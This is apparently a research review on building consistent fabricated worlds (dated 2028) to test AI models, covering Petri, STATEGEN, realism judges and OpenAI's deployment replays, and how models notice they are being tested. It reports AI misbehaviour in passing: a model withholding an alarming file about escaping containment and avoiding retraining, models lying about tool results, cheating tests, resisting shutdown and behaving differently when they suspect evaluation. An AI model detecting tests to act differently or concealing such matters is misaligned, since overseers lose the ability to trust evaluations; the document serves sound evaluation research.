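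Most of these checks establish that the day's events are present and reproducible. Only the last tests whether the events make sense, and its instructions are to accept the day unless it has a genuine defect, such as an impossible value. Wang and colleagues don't report how many days failed each check or how many contradictions remained. They removed quality checks one at a time, but only the checks on the tasks that agents perform in these worlds. Removing any one of them lowered the average score of a small model trained on the results by 2.6 to 9.3 points. Nobody has published the same experiment for the checks on the worlds themselves.

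None of the five is specifically a comparison with the real calendar or real history. Lars's story runs from 25 March to 10 April 2024, and in the published summary he checks the equipment for a Sunday service on day 6. That day was a Sunday, but it was also Easter, which a church technician would hardly overlook and which is missing from the summary.

A larger problem is that worlds set in different years start from the same copied websites. Lars's world is set in 2024, while another invented person has an invoice dated April 2026. Lars could therefore find a product on sale that didn't come out until 2025, and a target might notice.

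To set such a world in 2028, an evaluator would have to update most of its material or limit the target to a few sites. An average day adds about 31 KiB to a world that ends up at 59.3 MiB, so the invented daily activity makes up less than 1% of the total. Much of the rest presumably comes from the websites, which show the products, prices and news from when they were copied.

### A language model as the record keeper

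In STATEGEN, a language model called the state manager keeps the record and takes no part in the conversation. Separate models play the customer, the agent and the tools, and another grades the conversation afterwards.

Each scenario begins with a list of facts the customer knows and a list of facts the company's systems hold, such as balances and past payments. The second list becomes the initial state. When the agent calls a tool, the model simulating the tools reads the current state and writes a reply. The state manager then uses that state, the call and the reply to write the new state.

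Khedar and colleagues call their main rule "backend-is-truth". The state may contain only facts that were there at the start or that a tool with permission to make changes created. If the state contains no refund, for example, the tool has to report that it can't find one. Any specialist agents that the main agent consults use the same state, so that a finance agent and a disputes agent don't contradict each other about a payment.

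Unlike the formulas above, STATEGEN writes the reply first and updates the state from it, so a mistake in the reply can become part of the record. Suppose the target switches the firm to the new payroll software, and the model playing the billing tool wrongly confirms a price of $55. The tool had permission to make that change, so the state manager might record $55. Every later invoice would then repeat that price, contradicting the supplier's announcement. It would be safer to have a program update the state first and the tool then report the result.

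The rule is also only an instruction in a prompt. The state manager runs at temperature 0, which makes its output as repeatable as possible but doesn't prevent mistakes. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that the manager is "still an LLM, not a database" and may introduce subtle inconsistencies when a change affects several records at once. They are exploring the use of ordinary code for structured changes.

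The main result is an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls and results, across 49,331 conversations. This is weak evidence about whether the stored state works. The judge graded the agent rather than the model simulating the tools, and it saw the transcript and the expected final state but not the state at each step. The evaluation included no comparison without the state manager, and nobody had calibrated the judge against human ratings. The score was lower on two sets of customer-service scenarios, at 8.62 and 7.93.

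Two other parts of the design would suit a fabricated future. Before a scenario runs, a program and then a language model check the starting facts, for instance to make sure that a customer who disputes a charge has a matching charge on record. The simulated customer also never sees the state, so it can be ignorant or mistaken about what the company knows. However, the published algorithm gives it the whole transcript, including tool replies that a real customer wouldn't see. An evaluator should remove those replies, because otherwise a simulated colleague in the chat may mention an invoice that only the target has opened.

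### Working out the state from earlier replies

Both systems need a person or model to write down a world before the agent enters it. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping no separate record of the world. Instead, a language model plays every tool and works out the current state from the earlier calls and replies. The paper covered 65 invented applications, and producing and filtering one run cost about $0.54.

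Their published example is a food delivery app. The agent asks to see the shopping cart, and the model makes up five items. The agent removes two that cost more than $20, then asks for the cart again, and the model lists the other three. The totals are correct to the cent, with sales tax at 8.5% both times, although no database stores the cart or the tax rate.

The model also receives the task, the user's name and contact details, and a date and time that stay fixed throughout. A program first rejects badly formed calls, then checks the format of each reply. The model reviews its own replies to requests for information and can correct them. It doesn't review replies to calls that change something, because these are usually simple acknowledgements.

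To measure the remaining errors, Lee and colleagues had another model judge every reply in 1,000 successful runs, which contained 26,716 calls. It rated 96.0% of the replies as valid, but only 88.7% for the 469 requests whose correct answer depended on an earlier change, meaning it judged about 53 of those replies invalid. The overall rate understates this weakness because most replies only have to be plausible.

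These error rates add up over a run. The average run had about 27 calls, so if errors were independent, a 4% error rate would leave only about a third of runs without an invalid reply. A run with five requests that depend on earlier changes would have about a 55% chance of getting all five right. As with documents, errors probably cluster, and not every invalid reply is a visible contradiction. But these runs had passed a filter for success.

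The payroll example would expose another limit, which is that the model's prompt includes only earlier calls to the same application, to keep it short. If the target finds the $56 price in the accounting software and then opens its email, the prompt for simulating the email service won't include what the accounting software reported, so the model could write a message from the supplier that gives the price as $54. With a stored state, both applications would read the same entry.

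Lee and colleagues also ran the whole process with a model that had no access to earlier calls, then trained seven models on each version of the data. Training on the version with the history gave better results in all 28 comparisons. On the easier part of AppWorld, a test of agents using everyday apps, Qwen3.5-9B completed 25.2% of tasks untrained, 58.7% after training on data without the history and 74.5% after training on data with it. A simulated world with no memory between calls can therefore still be useful for training, so an evaluator can't take good training results as a sign that a world is consistent enough to convince a target.

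Saving replies instead of facts doesn't solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier system, SynthAgent, that stores one fixed reply for each call within a task. A repeated call gets the same reply even if the agent has changed something in between, so the cart would still show the steak after the agent had removed it.

### Keeping a state correct over a long run

A stored state helps only if the updates are right. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models make those updates. The model receives a story over several rounds and has to turn each part into changes to a stored state. An ordinary program holds the state and rejects changes with the wrong structure, but it doesn't add events that the model leaves out. In one illustration, a courier brings a card to a gate so that a guard can open the gate. A model could record that the gate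 opened without recording that the courier handed over the card.

Eight models ran the same nine stories at three levels of difficulty. They completed 69% to 81% of what the stories required, on average, and got relations between events, such as causes finishing before their effects began, right 51% to 74% of the time. Within each level of difficulty, both scores fell as the story went on.

The models had the most trouble with cause and effect. At the easiest level, where the world's objects and possible actions were already defined, they satisfied an average of 68% of the causal requirements. At the hardest level, where they got only a map and had to define everything else, the average fell to 36%. An evaluator who wants a model to update the payroll world should therefore define the products, people and permitted changes beforehand. A program could also reject any change whose cause is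 missing, such as an invoice at the new price before the supplier has announced it.

These figures need some caution. Chen and colleagues used the first three models' results to choose the nine stories, favoring ones that separated models well. A language model judged which required events had happened. The eight tested models include none from Anthropic and no version of GPT-6, so stronger models may do better.

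Another part of the study suggests that showing a model the stored state before every update works better than relying on its memory. The models had to predict how a simulated world would change, given only general descriptions of its rules. Without corrections, their accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.04 (out of 1) over a run. When the program showed them the true changes after each action, the score fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. The comparison is rough because the two tasks weren't identical. Even with those corrections, no model could reliably predict the world 48 time steps ahead.

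### Facts that nobody recorded

The target may ask for something that isn't in the stored state, such as the payroll supplier's office address. A model playing the tools will probably invent an address, and may invent a different one the next time. As with the ParallelEvents articles, the software should check each new detail against the record and then add it. WildAWM's planner gets some of this benefit by reading the actual contents of the previous day's files.

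The record can also contain values that conflict with each other. *SynthCorp* (2026) describes a simulated company in which business events update tables, policy documents and catalogue entries on a shared calendar, and a log tracks where everything came from. Its builders still plan to add protection against conflicts between the rows and columns of those tables. Without such protection, the payroll world could store a unit price of $56, a quantity of ten and a total of $550, and every tool would repeat the error.

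The stored state should also determine which events don't happen. In *OrgForge*, another simulated company, customers send emails only when something in the stored state gives them a reason to. If nobody complains about the payroll price, the reason should be that the state contains no unhappy customer, not that the evaluator forgot to write the complaint.

### Prose that misstates the record

A language model can misstate correct facts when it puts them into sentences. In *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026), a program keeps the log of events and language models write only the text. In a trial with ten incidents, this text matched the log much better than text from models working in a chain, scoring 0.46 higher on fidelity. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a stored record helps, though ten incidents is a small sample.

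When one of the chained models made up a fact, the next ones consistently copied it unchanged from document to document. Flynt counts this as a failure because the documents no longer match the log. A target can't see the log, so it could notice the error only if another tool read the correct value from the record. The evaluator still needs to know what the target read to be able to interpret its actions.

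In one WildAWM task, Lars misquotes a stored message. He says that the bar's owner wrote "Go, order it today," but the message, as printed in the paper, reads "Go - 4x QN90C, bezel's fine. Order today." The task passed all its quality checks. A busy technician might well misquote a message like that, but the same slip in an invoice or a contract would be much harder to explain.

A program can insert important figures and leave the model to write the sentences around them. A checker can then search the finished text for other prices and dates. It would still miss vague wording, so a person or another model has to read the documents the target is most likely to rely on.

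### People who should disagree

If every simulated worker reads the same up-to-date state, they will all know everything at once and never contradict each other. Real colleagues miss emails and remember old prices. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) tests agents on workplace records in which some sources give conflicting versions of the same information and some records are revised several times. A fabricated office needs both kinds of conflict, and the evaluator must be able to trace the cause of each one.

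If a colleague last read the news at time *u*, the software can use the stored history to write her messages from S(u), the state at that time, instead of the current state. For example, if she was on holiday from 10 to 20 February, she might still tell the target on the 21st that the payroll software costs $50. Once she has opened the supplier's email, her messages should give the new price.

Software can be out of date for similar reasons. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a system that keeps a searchable copy of each file alongside the original. After an agent edits a spreadsheet, the system marks the copy as stale, and the copy can return the old value until the system rereads the file. Search tools in an invented office could lag in the same way, as long as the delay is about the same each time and the old value really was in the file.

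Differences of opinion, such as the finance manager's suspicion that the supplier is bluffing, need their own records because they can't be inferred from when each person last read their email. The evaluator can store each belief under its holder's name, separate from the facts of the world, so that the manager stays suspicious from one message to the next.

These disagreements also make the task harder, because agents in *MMEnterprise-Bench* struggle with both kinds of conflict. If a target in 2028 pays the wrong amount, it may have relied on the colleague who was on holiday. The 2026 control therefore needs the same conflicts in the same messages and files.

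## Petri, where a language model invents the tool replies as it goes

Building a stored world state takes time, and an evaluator testing hundreds of scenarios may not want to build one for each. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that needs only a short description of each scenario. A language model, called the auditor, plays the user and makes up the tool replies during the test. Anthropic built Petri to look for many kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users and undermining oversight, not to test whether behaviour depends on the date. An evaluator could still use it to run a test set in a fabricated 2028, but the auditor would have to keep that world consistent as it went along.

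### How a run works

A person starts by writing a seed instruction, a few sentences telling the auditor what to set up and look for. In one published example, the target advises a wealth management firm, and the auditor has to create client files revealing that an update tomorrow will make the target favour high-risk investments. For the payroll test, the person could write that it is March 2028, that the price rose from $50 to $56 on 14 February, and that the target can search the web, read email and open files.

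The auditor writes the target's system prompt, defines its tools and sends the first message. When the target calls a tool, the auditor writes an imitation of the tool's output. If the target searches for news of the price rise, the auditor invents headlines, and if the target opens one, the auditor invents the article.

The auditor can also roll the conversation back, which removes the latest messages from the target's view, and try something else from an earlier point. Each continuation is a branch, and the target sees only the branch it is in. At the end, a judge model picks out quotations from the transcript and then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user. Anthropic found that the judge made up fewer details when it had to collect quotations first.

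Petri's main attraction is speed. Anthropic used it to recreate in about 15 minutes an experiment that originally took more than an afternoon to build.

### Where contradictions come from

The auditor often invents a fact before working out its consequences. In a transcript from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the target lists the files on a simulated computer, and the auditor's reply includes one program of 892 bytes and another of 347. On a real computer, a file's listed size matches its contents automatically, but if the target had opened the larger program, the auditor would have had to write one exactly 892 bytes long.

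Arithmetic causes similar trouble. If an invoice bills for 43 employees at $56 each, the total has to be $2,408 and the payroll file has to list 43 people. Anthropic warned that an auditor may struggle to simulate complex software or large calculations, and the auditor couldn't run code in the first version of Petri.

Auditors also get dates wrong. In one of Anthropic's examples, the messages were dated 2024, although many of the targets had learned about later events in training. Such a target can tell that the conversation isn't live, because the present can't be earlier than its training data. An auditor simulating 2028 could easily slip into earlier dates too, because nearly every email and article it learned from is dated before then.

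When Gemini 2.5 Pro served as the auditor in Anthropic's tests, it confused its role with the target's about 10% of the time, and about 30% of its transcripts contained at least one malformed tool call.

The Opus 4.5 system card describes how a single error of this kind can spoil a result. The auditor meant to show an early version of the model a file that might tempt it to misbehave. Because of a formatting mistake, the model saw two versions of the file. One contained harmless tips about the computer, and the other explained how to escape containment and avoid retraining. The model told the user only about the harmless version.

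That omission would look like concealment if the target had seen only one version of the file, but it saw two conflicting versions and may have dismissed the alarming one as a malfunction or an attack. Anthropic thinks the most likely cause is training that teaches the model to ignore malformed or suspicious tool replies. A contradiction can therefore make a test hard to interpret even if the target never mentions it.

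A separate auditor runs each test and invents its own office, so the 2028 version and its 2026 control will differ in names, sums and tone as well as in the date. An evaluator would have to average out those differences over many runs of each version or put the wording of the key documents in the seed. Petri allows the latter, and in one of Anthropic's experiments the seed specified what the auditor should do at every step.

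### What rollback can and cannot repair

If the auditor writes an invoice for $55 and then notices that the seed specifies $56, it can roll back one step and rewrite the invoice without the target seeing the first version. This works only if the auditor notices the mistake. If the mistake is forty steps old, rolling back also discards everything the target has done since. Even restarting the whole conversation won't remove a hidden date, because the auditor didn't write it.

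Rollback can also introduce contradictions if the abandoned branches stay in the auditor's context. For example, if the target dealt with an account manager called Anna in a discarded branch, the auditor might refer to her in the next branch as if the target had already dealt with her. Software that stores the world state would also have to restore the version saved at the rollback point.

Rollback can remove a target's remarks about being tested, but it doesn't make the target less suspicious. If a target mentions a possible test in 30% of branches, and the auditor rolls back up to twice whenever this happens, only 2.7% of the final branches will contain such a remark, assuming the branches are independent. In some of the other branches, the target may suspect a test without writing so.

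In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) told the auditor to watch for voiced suspicion, roll back to before it appeared and rewrite its own message to be more realistic. Voiced suspicion fell in the final branches, but they abandoned the approach.

Souly and colleagues count suspicion in three ways to show the effect of rollback: in the last branch, in any branch, and as an average over all branches. In the imaginary example, the rate would be 2.7% for the last branch and 30% for any branch. A published rate of evaluation awareness from Petri means little unless readers know which of these counts it is.

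### Suspicion from the task and from the environment

Even a perfectly consistent environment can't prevent suspicion that comes from the task itself. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes the tool's second version, gives examples of both task cues and environment cues. Task cues include unusual authority, sensitive information and contradictory goals, and many scenarios need them to bring out the behaviour under study. Environment cues include implausible users, inconsistent tool replies and obviously planted temptations, which the evaluator can usually avoid.

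An invented date doesn't clearly belong to either group. A model still in use in March 2028 would also be about two years past its cutoff, and it might suspect a test for that reason alone, as Mythos 5 sometimes did with genuine 2026 dates. The evaluator needs to remove only the suspicion caused by errors in the fabricated 2028, such as a file that changes size between two listings.

Souly and colleagues designed their case study to separate the two causes. They had noticed that without enough guidance, Petri's auditor could invent suspiciously convenient tools and write obviously fake replies, so they gave the target a fixed system prompt and set of tools modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. To find out how Claude Code works, they intercepted the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, still wrote the user's messages and the tool replies.

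For comparison, they collected real transcripts of the institute's staff using Claude Code, had a model summarise the task in each one, and then had the auditor simulate those tasks. Since the real and simulated transcripts covered the same ordinary work, any difference between them should come mostly from the environment.

They then showed models a real transcript beside a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most of the Claude models they tried did worse than chance (50%). The best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. In another comparison, Sonnet 4.5 judged standard Petri more test-like than the improved setup 74% of the time.

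For every model, the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research were still distinguishable from real use. The models' explanations often cited the high stakes and the sensitive subject. The fixed prompt and tools had made the environment more convincing, but the task still looked unusual.

A simulation set in a fabricated 2028 may not do as well as the ordinary tasks did, because those were set in the present and involved routine coding, which left the auditor far fewer new facts to keep consistent. A score below 50% also doesn't show that a model can't tell the difference. A model that is reliably wrong detects a difference but misclassifies it, and a later model may classify it correctly.

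Souly and colleagues also found that telling the auditor to look for misalignment sometimes led it to make harmless tasks more worrying. In one case, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one about solving pupils' homework instead of teaching them. An auditor told to look for bad behaviour in 2028 might fill the news with AI scandals, and the evaluator then couldn't tell whether the target was reacting to the date or to the scandals.

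### Making Petri more realistic

A simulated user can be entirely consistent and still give itself away by sounding like a machine. Anthropic compared the first Petri's user messages with those of real people and found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

To make Petri 2.0 more realistic, Anthropic added a realism classifier, a language model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand, adding concrete background, such as specific and varied names and places, so that the auditor had less to invent.

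On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced evaluation awareness by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. Together they reduced it by 47.3%, close to the roughly 51% expected if the two worked independently. These are median relative reductions, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 10.5% with both. They cover only suspicion that the models put into words.

Because Anthropic had moved the opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material, some targets missed them altogether. In the payroll test, the target might likewise never open the email about the February release.

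Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real material, including system prompts, tool definitions and program code. They then showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one real, and measured the realism win rate, which is how often the judge picked the test as the real one. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The UK institute's 62% accuracy corresponds to a win rate of 38%.

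The main experiment used five scenarios in which the target has to fix a program without altering its tests, one of which is impossible to pass. The average win rate was 4.6% with standard Petri and 32.8% with the real material. Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat on the tests significantly more or less often, so a large gain in realism doesn't always change behaviour.

The real material helped little in a scenario where the target could resist being shut down. The win rate stayed near 0% with the original seed. A more detailed seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%. The main problem in this scenario was the task itself. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests.

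In one of the coding scenarios, when the auditor had real material, the judge's written reasoning described the test as "too clean" much less often, but described the tool results as inconsistent slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the auditor had more trouble keeping track of the richer environments. A real program has many files that depend on one another, so when the target edits one, the auditor has to work out how the edit affects the rest.

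In critique refinement, introduced later in 2026, the auditor drafts its next message or tool reply, and the target model, in a separate role, criticises the draft's realism. The auditor then revises the draft, and the target model chooses the more realistic version. Researchers can repeat this for more rounds, or run several rounds side by side and compare the winning versions with each other.

With two rounds in each of four parallel attempts, the realism win rate roughly tripled for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also rose for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and voiced evaluation awareness fell by about half. Each further multiplication of compute raised the win rate by a roughly constant amount. Using a similar amount of compute for longer audits with rollback brought out more bad behaviour, but even the most realistic branch was much less convincing than a refined one.

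The same researchers built DISH (Deployment Imitating SWE-agent Harness). A harness is the software around a model that supplies its system prompt and tools. DISH runs the target inside a real harness, such as Claude Code, while the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool replies. In coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate for all five targets, but they voiced suspicion about as often as before. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target, though still below 50%.

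The repairs differ in how much they help with contradictions:

| Repair | What becomes more realistic | Effect on contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed system prompt and tools | The target's starting point | Keeps the tool definitions stable, but not the replies |
| More detailed seeds | The background of the story | Settles some facts in advance |
| Realism classifier | Each action by the auditor | Can catch those it recognises |
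| Real prompts, tools and code | The surroundings | Slightly more complaints about inconsistent replies |
| Critique refinement | Each message and tool reply | Can catch those the target model notices |
| DISH | The system prompt, tools and automatic reminders | Little, because the auditor still writes the replies |

Only the more detailed seeds address the cause, by giving the auditor facts to refer to, and they can't cover everything the target might ask about. The realism classifier and critique refinement check for contradictions after the auditor has drafted them. This still helps, because a contradiction the target can't spot is unlikely to make it suspicious. But nobody has published how many contradictions either method removes, so most of the gain in win rate could come from better style.

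Critique refinement also relies on an honest critic. A model with the goal of recognising tests could approve drafts that still contained a giveaway. This would be especially worrying in a search for hidden behaviour, because the evaluator doesn't yet know whether to trust the target.

Real material and real harnesses also have a drawback in a fabricated future, because they come from the present. Code has dated comments and version numbers, and a harness may insert today's date. An evaluator would have to update all of this to 2028 without losing the realism that made it worth using.

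### How far to trust the realism win rate

Researchers found in 2026 that the realism win rate depends heavily on the order of the transcripts. Judges were more likely to accept a test as real when they read it second. For Sonnet 4.5, the position changed the average win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points, more than the entire improvement Kissane and colleagues reported. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

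The researchers also asked the same judges to rate each transcript separately from 0 to 10. No test transcript scored higher than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. But when the judges compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the test transcripts won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. The gap between the two judges is hard to dismiss, even though the study used only ten test transcripts and ten real ones.

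Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 as the judge for their main result, so the 32.8% probably overstates how realistic a stronger judge would find their audits. The improvement from 4.6% is more trustworthy, since the same judge assessed both conditions. Kissane and colleagues also found that when Sonnet 4.5 rated conversations separately, it sometimes confidently rated real ones as tests.

No real transcripts from 2028 exist, so if the judge compares a test dated 2028 with a real conversation from 2026, it may pick out the test from the date alone. An evaluator could instead measure the win rate on the 2026 control, which would cover style and tools but not the invented events. To detect contradictions, counting how often the judge mentions inconsistent tool results in its reasoning would be more informative.

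### Invented news that the target ignored

The Opus 4.5 system card also describes the closest thing to a fabricated future in any published Petri-style audit. The user asked an early version of the model what it would most like to look up about how the world had changed since its training cutoff. It chose interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, and searched the web. The auditor replied with invented news that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. One article, supposedly from *MIT Technology Review*, had a web address dated 15 September 2025, after the model's public training data ended in May 2025.

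The system prompt had said that the user wouldn't see the search results. The target described recent progress in the field from what it already knew and didn't mention the scandal it had found.

Anthropic then examined the model's internal features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to particular concepts. A feature for prompt injection, meaning text planted in the model's input to manipulate it, was active on the search results. Features for ignoring such text and for holding back one's true thoughts were also active. Anthropic also had the model continue the conversation as the user, and in one continuation the user was a researcher who admitted to planting the fake results.

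Several invented reports gave the same account, but that didn't make the news believable. Dramatic claims about the model's own developer may have been too improbable. This is one transcript from an unfinished model, so it doesn't show how often models reject invented news. But it qualifies Slocum and colleagues' finding that search results are an effective place to put invented facts.

It also shows why an evaluator can't assume that a target accepts the news just because it doesn't object. A target might ignore the news from 2028 and keep working as if the year were 2026, and the transcript would look normal. The payroll test should therefore include a task the target can do correctly only by using the news, such as preparing a budget at the new price of $56.

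### How often current models suspect a test

How often models voice suspicion of a test varies too much between models and tests for any single figure to describe the present. In Anthropic's own audits, Opus 4.5 discussed the possibility of a test in fewer than 10% of about 1,800 investigations. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites the UK institute's tests of Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72%, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

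*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports signs in pre-release tests that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool replies and synthetic data. The company describes its methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026). An environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so an evaluator should recheck a fabricated 2028 before reusing it on a new model.

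Models that suspect a test don't always behave more safely. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test and in similar real use. According to Infobae, the models voiced awareness of a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, yet all six behaved less safely in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

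The models' beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more. The test measured whether they respected warnings. When they guessed this, they succeeded 61.3% of the time, but when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, they succeeded 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its score, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the score substantially in opposite directions.

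If this carries over to a fabricated future, some mistakes will do more damage than others. A user who asks too many questions may make the target suspect that its bookkeeping is being tested, but that suspicion might not change its date-dependent behaviour. An email supposedly from 2028 with a 2026 date in its header is worse, because it suggests that somebody is faking the date and hints at what the test is about.

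## Replaying real conversations instead of inventing new ones

An evaluator can avoid much of the work of keeping invented material consistent by using real material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses an unreleased model to replay real ChatGPT conversations. The aim was to predict how often the new model would misbehave in ordinary use, not to find out whether its behaviour depends on the date, but the work still shows which problems remain when the conversations are real.

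### How a replay works

Suppose a bookkeeper asked ChatGPT in January 2026 how to record a price rise, then sent two follow-up questions. The researchers pick one user message at random, say the first follow-up. They keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's answer. The new model then writes a single reply, because simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

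The study used about 1.3 million conversations that users had with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. These users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. The researchers excluded business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so the sample lacks many of the cases where several documents have to be consistent.

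Another model grades each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about what a tool returned. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast rate. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model the same way and compare the rates.

As with real news, nobody has to make the start of a replay consistent, and any mistakes in it are realistic. The bookkeeper's invoice adds up because a real supplier's software added it up, and any news she mentions fits the date because she had just read it.

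Parts of a replayed conversation can still look out of place. The earlier answers come from the old model and may not resemble the new model's own. Removing personal details could also make a record inconsistent, for example if the software deletes a colleague's name from one message but misses it in the next.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

The replay accurately predicted how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools. It forecast 198 of every 100,000 replies, up from 65 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and Williams and colleagues later measured 207. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been a closer forecast.

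Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The researchers also compared the replays with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7.

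The researchers had also registered a prediction that replays would beat the assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next. The replays did not beat it for GPT-5.4 (*p* = 0.66), partly because many of its rates were close to GPT-5.2's. The team also improved the replay software and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before looking at the real rates.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the real ones, any difference from the real rates had to come from the test setup or from chance. The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from that used for real customers, and they have since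 fixed this.

Replays are not very useful for studying rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Behaviour that begins in 2028 is even harder to find, because a larger sample of conversations from 2026 would contain no more signs of 2028 than a smaller one.

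### Whether the model could tell

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to classify whole transcripts as real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how people were overseeing or grading it.

| Measure | Real use | Replays | Purpose-built tests |
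|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning discusses oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The replays were almost indistinguishable from real use, but this was an easy case. GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started, so the earlier answers were in its own style. A new model continuing an older model's conversations might detect the replay more often. The purpose-built tests were easy to spot, often because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py".

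Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion that comes from the environment from suspicion that comes from the task. Replaying a real conversation removes most of the suspicion that comes from the environment. It removes less of the suspicion that comes from the task, because a randomly chosen chat seldom gives a model the chance to do anything very harmful. An evaluator who adds such a chance to the bookkeeper's conversation is inventing material again.

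### When the new model leaves the record

A record contains replies only to what the old model did. If the old model opened the March invoice and the new one tries to open the supplier's contract, the record may not include the contract. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, so it has many chances to depart from the record. Letting an unreleased model use live systems would solve this, but the model could then leak real data or damage real files.

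Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tool replies, as Petri's auditor does, but gave it four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call can get the identical reply and a similar call a plausible variation
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, on which it can run commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and replies from other sessions
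- read-only access to network services

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI's staff had held with GPT-5.4, replaying them with GPT-5.5. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the continuations in random order. The realism win rate rose from 11.6% without the aids to 49.5% with all four, and each aid appeared to help on its own.

A rate near 50% is impressive, but it comes from one judge. The researchers also spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's, so the simulator may work better against this judge than it would against others. In a second, reassuring check, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions and found that its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000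 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither check counts contradictions, and the four aids probably differ in how well they prevent contradictions. The copy of the code should work best, because it acts as a stored world state. The original session becomes less useful as the target departs from it. For example, if the target cancels a subscription that the old model kept, repeating the recorded account page would contradict the cancellation.

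If the target has network access during a replay, read-only services won't reflect its actions, and they will show current information unless they keep old versions. For example, if an evaluator replays a March session in June, the code will be from March but a project's task list may be from June.

### Moving a record into the future

Replays can only use conversations that have already happened, so they can't extend past the present. As with real headlines, using an old model would leave more time between its training cutoff and the present, but it wouldn't test a new model.

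*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives some idea of how much the period of a conversation matters. Sheahan and Carroll replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with recent OpenAI models. In the main paper's version of this comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent private conversations. The period seems to matter only moderately for everyday chat, but errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks than for the rest. The WildChat conversations were older than the models' knowledge, not newer, and the study didn't measure the models' estimates of the current year.

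An evaluator might instead take a real record from 2026 and move every date forward two years. Williams and colleagues don't report trying this, so what follows is analysis, not a tested method.

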